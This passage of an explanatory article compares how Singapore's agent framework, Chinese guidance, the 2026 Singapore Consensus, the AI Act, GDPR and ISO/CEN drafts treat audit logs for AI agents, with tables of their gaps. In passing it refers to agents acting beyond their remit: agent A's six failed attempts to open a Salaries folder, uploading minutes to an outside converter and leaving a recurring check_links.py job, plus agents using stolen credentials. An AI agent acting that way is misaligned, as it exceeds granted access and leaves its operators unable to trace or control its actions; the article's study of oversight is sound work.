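Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, has a governance framework specifically for AI agents. The regulator asks organisations to extend identity management to agents, so they can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. It also asks developers to give each agent only the tools it needs.

Chinese guidance is more direct about logs. A national cybersecurity standards committee asks operators of large models to keep logs of system and user activity, and the national computer emergency team recommends a complete log audit for open-source agents. China's internet regulator has also called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. Such a register could have helped Hugging Face in July only if the agents had presented a registered identity,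 and agents using stolen credentials would have had no reason to do that.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest to describing an audit trail for agents. It grew out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. The main report sets priorities for safety research, and a companion report on agents adds ten principles. One of these is auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

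The companion report divides the work between three parties:

| Party | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployer | Adapt the logging to the agent's work, protect the log, make it tamper-evident, and use it for monitoring and alerts |
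| Operator of the orchestration layer | Keep the records coherent across agents and organisations |

An orchestration layer is software that assigns tasks to several agents and passes work between them. Where one exists, its operator is the sensible choice for the last task because it already sees every handover. Agents A and B have no such layer and interact only through the budget file. The agents on OpenAI's message board also organised themselves through a service that nobody had set up for that purpose. In cases like these, the operator of the shared service seems the best candidate because its log covers every agent that writes to it, but the report doesn't assign the operator this task.

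The report also claims that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging, but it doesn't mention tamper-evidence, and it ties the log's contents to three purposes instead of requiring enough detail for a full reconstruction.

The Singapore Consensus is not binding. It describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and the companion report describes its findings as exploratory. A company could still copy the division of duties into its contracts. If agent A's supplier had promised to log every tool call with its outcome, Tomas's company could hold the supplier to that promise today.

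### Four questions for each text

The table shows whether each law or standard requires a record of attempts, side effects and leftover artefacts, and whether it lets outsiders inspect that record. "Open" means the text neither clearly requires nor excludes the item.

| Text | Attempts | Side effects | Residual artefacts | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging and incident articles (high-risk systems only, from December 2027) | Open: only if relevant to risk or monitoring | Open: same condition | Open: not named | Partly: authorities can request logs, but affected parties get no general right to them |
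| GDPR (in force, personal data only) | Open: not named | Partly: the effects of a data breach | Partly: leftover copies of personal data must go when no longer needed | Partly: data protection authorities, and individuals for their own data |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Partly: user requests and outcomes, failed operations, retries | Open: depends on the provider's view of the risk | Open: no trigger of its own | Partly: sets conditions for third-party access |
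| prEN 18229-1 (2026 draft) | Open: the definition of an event is broad enough, but the duty depends on hazards | Open: same reason | Open: no category of its own | Partly: an authority or the provider must be able to verify how the system worked |
| Singapore Consensus (not binding) | Yes: tool calls, outcomes and rejected plans | Partly: outputs and outcomes, but not every change a command causes | Open: not named | Partly: "authorised parties", without saying who they are |

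Only the Singapore Consensus clearly calls for a record of attempts, and nobody has to follow it. The AI Act and the two drafts could lead to a good record of attempts and side effects if the provider takes a broad view of risk. A provider with a narrow view could leave out agent A's six failed attempts to access Salaries and argue that they caused no harm.

These laws and standards are weakest on what agents leave behind. The GDPR covers the unpacked salary file because it contains personal data, but it doesn't cover the weekly run of check_links.py. None of the five texts calls for a register of what agents create or a search for leftovers at the end of a run, which is a serious omission given the events of July.

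Authorities are better placed to inspect an agent's logs than the people it affects. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can demand the logs of a high-risk system from its provider. Under ISO/IEC 24970, according to VDE, a third party needs the necessary permissions and must guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. These conditions are reasonable and protect against careless handling, but they don't help a supplier or public agency whose request the operator refuses.

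Such a party may have to rely on other laws. According to the commentary on Mondaq, breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim when an agent misuses a service, and laws against unauthorised access may also apply. Each side would then need evidence, but several organisations with different interests hold the records.

The commentary also proposes a practical test that doesn't depend on which law applies. A company picks one important agent task and tries to answer these questions from its records alone:

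- What instructions and limits did the agent have?
- Which model and configuration ran?
- Which credentials and tools did it use?
- Which outside systems or people did it contact?
- Which actions needed approval?
- Which records can someone still edit?
- Which records will exist in 90 days?

The harness, gateway and file store records are enough to answer the first three questions about agent A's run. The upload of the minutes to an online PDF converter is part of the answer to the fourth, but only telemetry could show whether check_links.py contacted anyone else. No action needed approval, which the person responsible for Salaries may not expect. The last question concerns 31 December, 90 days after the run, when the company's own transcript should still exist but the AI provider's copy and the converter's access log may be gone.
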